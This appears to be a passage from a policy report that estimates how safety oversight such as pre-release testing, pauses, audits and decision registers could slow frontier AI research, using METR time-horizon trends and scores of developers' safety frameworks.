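This assumes that the developer's own researchers can use the model while customers wait, an assumption that now matters a great deal. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, studied internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to AI research probably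 accounted for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

Suppose researchers work at 2.0 times their unaided speed with a new model and 1.8 times with the previous one. If they have to wait 30 days for safety tests before using the new model, they do the equivalent of 54 days of unaided work instead of 60. Making up the missing six days of work takes three days at the new speed. In this example, withholding the model from customers doesn't directly delay research, withholding it from staff delays research by three days, and stopping all research delays it by 30.

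None of the finance studies closely matches a pause in training, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 have no comparison group. Implant makers never made up the work they lost when suppliers left, but a pause of a few weeks may be easier to recover from because the developer still has its researchers and their plans when it ends.

Safety work can also slow progress by using computing that would otherwise improve the models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing used for training grows four to five times a year. If a developer's computing grows 4.5 times a year and it permanently gives a tenth of it to safety, the computing left for improving its models will always be about 26 days behind where it would otherwise have been. This lag is modest, and OpenAI seems not to have delivered even the computing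 it had promised its Superalignment team.

Moving researchers to safety work is likely to slow progress more, since a company cannot increase its experienced staff 4.5-fold in a year. Formal approvals also take time, and Allen's results for young research companies suggest that such approvals can narrow the range of research.

Oversight might also lead researchers to propose less exploratory projects. The best evidence comes from the majority voting laws. Companies did less exploratory work after these laws, and patenting fell less where large investors had more experience with innovative companies. An AI safety committee that understands the research might limit the loss in the same way. The comparison is loose, because those investors could vote directors out over poor results, whereas a safety committee may only be able to delay the work.

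The effect on talent could be positive or negative. More inventors left companies that went public, but perhaps only because they could sell their shares. An early draft of the study of corporate opportunity waivers by Tran and two co-authors (2022) also reported unusually many inventor departures, but most of the study's results did not replicate.

Some researchers, including Jan Leike, have resigned from AI developers because they thought the companies weren't cautious enough, and others might resign if a committee kept stopping their work. Nobody has counted how many researchers safety oversight attracts or drives away.

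### What a month's delay costs

METR's measure of AI progress, the time horizon, helps show what these delays could mean. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the paper's new, harder tasks.

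If a developer starts with a 27-hour horizon and the trend continues, a single 30-day stop leaves it 30 days behind from then on. The horizon would have grown by a factor of 2^0.27, or about 1.21, in those 30 days, so the delayed horizon is 17% shorter than it would have been. If oversight instead slows the research permanently, so that doubling takes 4.0 months, the loss keeps growing.

| | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
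|---|---|---|
| No delay | 272 hours | 2,743 hours |
| One 30-day stop | 225 hours (17% shorter) | 2,269 hours (17% shorter) |
| Doubling every 4.0 months | 216 hours (21% shorter) | 1,728 hours (37% shorter) |

The 30-day stop sets progress back more than the slower doubling for about the first ten months, but less after that. An overseer who avoids major pauses but slightly slows all work could therefore delay progress more than one who stops all work once for a month.

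Repeated reviews turn the one-off delay into a growing one if each review stops work that the next model depends on. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If research stops for 12 days in each cycle, the same progress takes 122 days instead of 110, and the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 4.0. If it stops for 30 days, the doubling time rises to about 4.6 months, and after one year the horizon is 39% shorter than it would be without the pauses.

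If researchers instead build the next model while reviewers test the last one, each release comes 30 days late, but the delays do not accumulate. The released models' horizon stays 17% below where it would have been.

This overlap becomes harder as research speeds up. If a developer needed only 20 days to build each model and its one review team needed 30 days to check it, a queue would form. The developer could hire a second team or skip reviewing some models it did not plan to release. But if reviewers had to approve each model before the developer could build on it, the speed of review would limit the speed of research.

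### Catching up after a pause

Growth in computing power may let a developer recover part of a one-off delay. Two recent mathematical models differ on this. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), computing power stops growing during a pause, and the developer then resumes the same path and never recovers the lost time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), computing power keeps growing during the pause. The next milestone is late by the full length of the pause, but the developer then moves through later stages faster than it would have without the pause.

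If progress depends only on the total computing a developer has used, and its computing supply grows 4.5 times a year, the processors it will have a year from now could do the work lost in a 30-day stop in about seven days. The horizon would then be about 4% shorter than without the stop, not 17%. The true figure is probably between the two, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and more processors won't shorten that wait. Catching up may also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning that computing left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

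When research is faster, the same delay produces a larger capability gap. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a developer 30 days behind would have a horizon 32% shorter.

The time horizon is an imperfect measure because equal percentage increases do not always represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters less for the example because the irregular stretch was between about 2 and 30 minutes, far below 27 hours. However, the reanalysis did not cover METR's new, harder tasks.

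The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while one plausible error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time in the example is wrong by 10%, a 30-day delay shortens the horizon by 16% to 19%. But the slowdown from 3.6 to 4.0 months is only 11%, so outsiders could easily mistake a real slowdown caused by oversight for a measurement error.

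### What developers promise in writing

To compare developers, researchers would need a measure of how much oversight each one has. The most detailed attempt uses their frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A developer that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

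The table gives the scores for eight of them.

| Developer | Overall | Risk governance | Board-level risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 10% or less | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
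| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% or less | 0% |

Only three of the twelve companies scored above 10% for oversight by a board-level risk committee. Anthropic was one of them, but it received only partial credit because its safety reports go to the whole board rather than a designated committee. It scored 75% on a separate criterion for its outside trust. Naver, a South Korean company, scored as well as OpenAI on the committee criterion but had one of the lowest overall scores, so having a committee does not guarantee a strong safety policy overall.

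Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50% for describing who decides whether a model goes ahead, but none scored above 50% for a commitment to halt development when safeguards prove inadequate.

### Why the scores cannot show the effect of oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest safety scores, and their models took the top two places in the November 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. This does not show that oversight is harmless or helpful, because money, computing power and talent help a company both build strong models and write detailed policies. Developers whose models are becoming dangerous also have more reason to write such policies, so capability may raise safety scores rather than the reverse.

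The score is also an uncertain measure of oversight. Stelling and colleagues assessed what developers wrote rather than what they did. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Other assessors who use wider evidence rank developers differently. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Anthropic's score is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026, nine months before the model ranking.

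Even perfectly accurate scores would cover only twelve companies. With so few, a correlation between safety and capability would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so a moderate effect in either direction could easily go unnoticed. The scores also leave out some important competitors. Six companies promised to publish frameworks but did not, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never promised to.

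A model ranking also reflects years of earlier work that new oversight could not have affected. A better measure would be how each developer's rate of progress changes after its oversight changes. But a difference-in-differences study of this kind would lack a suitable comparison company, as would a study of OpenAI's pauses.

Regression discontinuity does not solve the problem either. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks, so researchers could in principle compare companies just above and below the size threshold, but there are probably far too few such companies. Mathematical models cannot replace this evidence, because their results depend on assumed numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes its calibration as an illustrative scenario that does not identify a causal relationship from observed AI outcomes.

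### Audits as a source of data

Better evidence would have to come from inside the developers. Gomez and colleagues propose that each developer set up an internal audit team to check whether its safety controls work and report directly to the board. Seven of the twelve developers in the framework study, including OpenAI, scored zero for this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages major risks adequately, but it does not specify who should do the work.

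How much an audit slows the work depends on whether it examines the models, the systems around them or the company's decisions. Testing a model for dangerous abilities causes the most delay, because the developer may have to wait for the result before releasing the model. Checking access controls and monitoring causes less delay, and might have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Checking whether a safety committee receives reports and can use its powers causes little delay, because it does not directly restrict the technical work.

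At a pace of one major model every 110 days, an annual audit would come after about three releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore consider quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits, with less frequent checks for controls that change slowly. They suggest combining a chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists, but recognise that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

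To help researchers measure how much oversight slows development, auditors could record how long each review lasted, which work stopped, and whether staff did other work in the meantime. They could also note when a team abandoned a project because it expected a refusal, which would not appear in any public record.

Even researchers with access may not be able to publish what they find. METR had unusually wide access for its study of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Researchers might get more evidence if developers published the lengths of reviews without describing the models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Those evaluators could check the published figures.

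### Public registers of decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record of every important decision about a frontier model, written before the company acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. The company would add the outcome later. A supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary naming the decision-maker and stating whether anyone had challenged the decision and what happened. The challengers' names would stay private so that junior staff could object without being punished for it.

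The register would have to include decisions made long before a release, such as which test results the developer treated as minor. Otherwise it would miss most of the choices that affect research. A developer could start publishing summaries on its own without slowing its work or revealing technical secrets, although the register would add some administrative cost and expose the developer to criticism.

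They also want developers to publish how long each system takes to build and how long it takes to check. These figures would show whether reviews are becoming a bottleneck. With a record of what researchers did during each review as well, outsiders could replace the assumed 110-day cycle and 30-day review with real figures.

A register could allow comparisons within a single company, which would avoid many of the problems of comparing different developers. If a developer required committee approval for training runs above a certain amount of computing, researchers could compare what happened after runs just above and just below the limit. Staff might shrink their runs to avoid the committee, as French companies seem to stay just below 50 employees, but researchers could detect this if the register recorded the size of every run.

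A developer could get stronger evidence by using a lottery, as California's safety inspectors did. It would review every project that seemed dangerous and randomly choose which low-risk projects also got a full review. If the reviewed low-risk projects produced fewer or less ambitious results than the unreviewed ones, the difference would directly estimate how much the reviews reduced output or ambition. The lottery would not show the effect of reviewing the most dangerous projects, because none of those could safely go without a review.

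Publishing numbers can also distort behaviour. If outsiders judged a safety committee by how many projects it stopped, it might stop harmless ones to look strict. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore prefer to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. That count would also be useful for studying progress, because a team may lose a few days by changing a risky experiment but may lose the discovery if it has to abandon the work.
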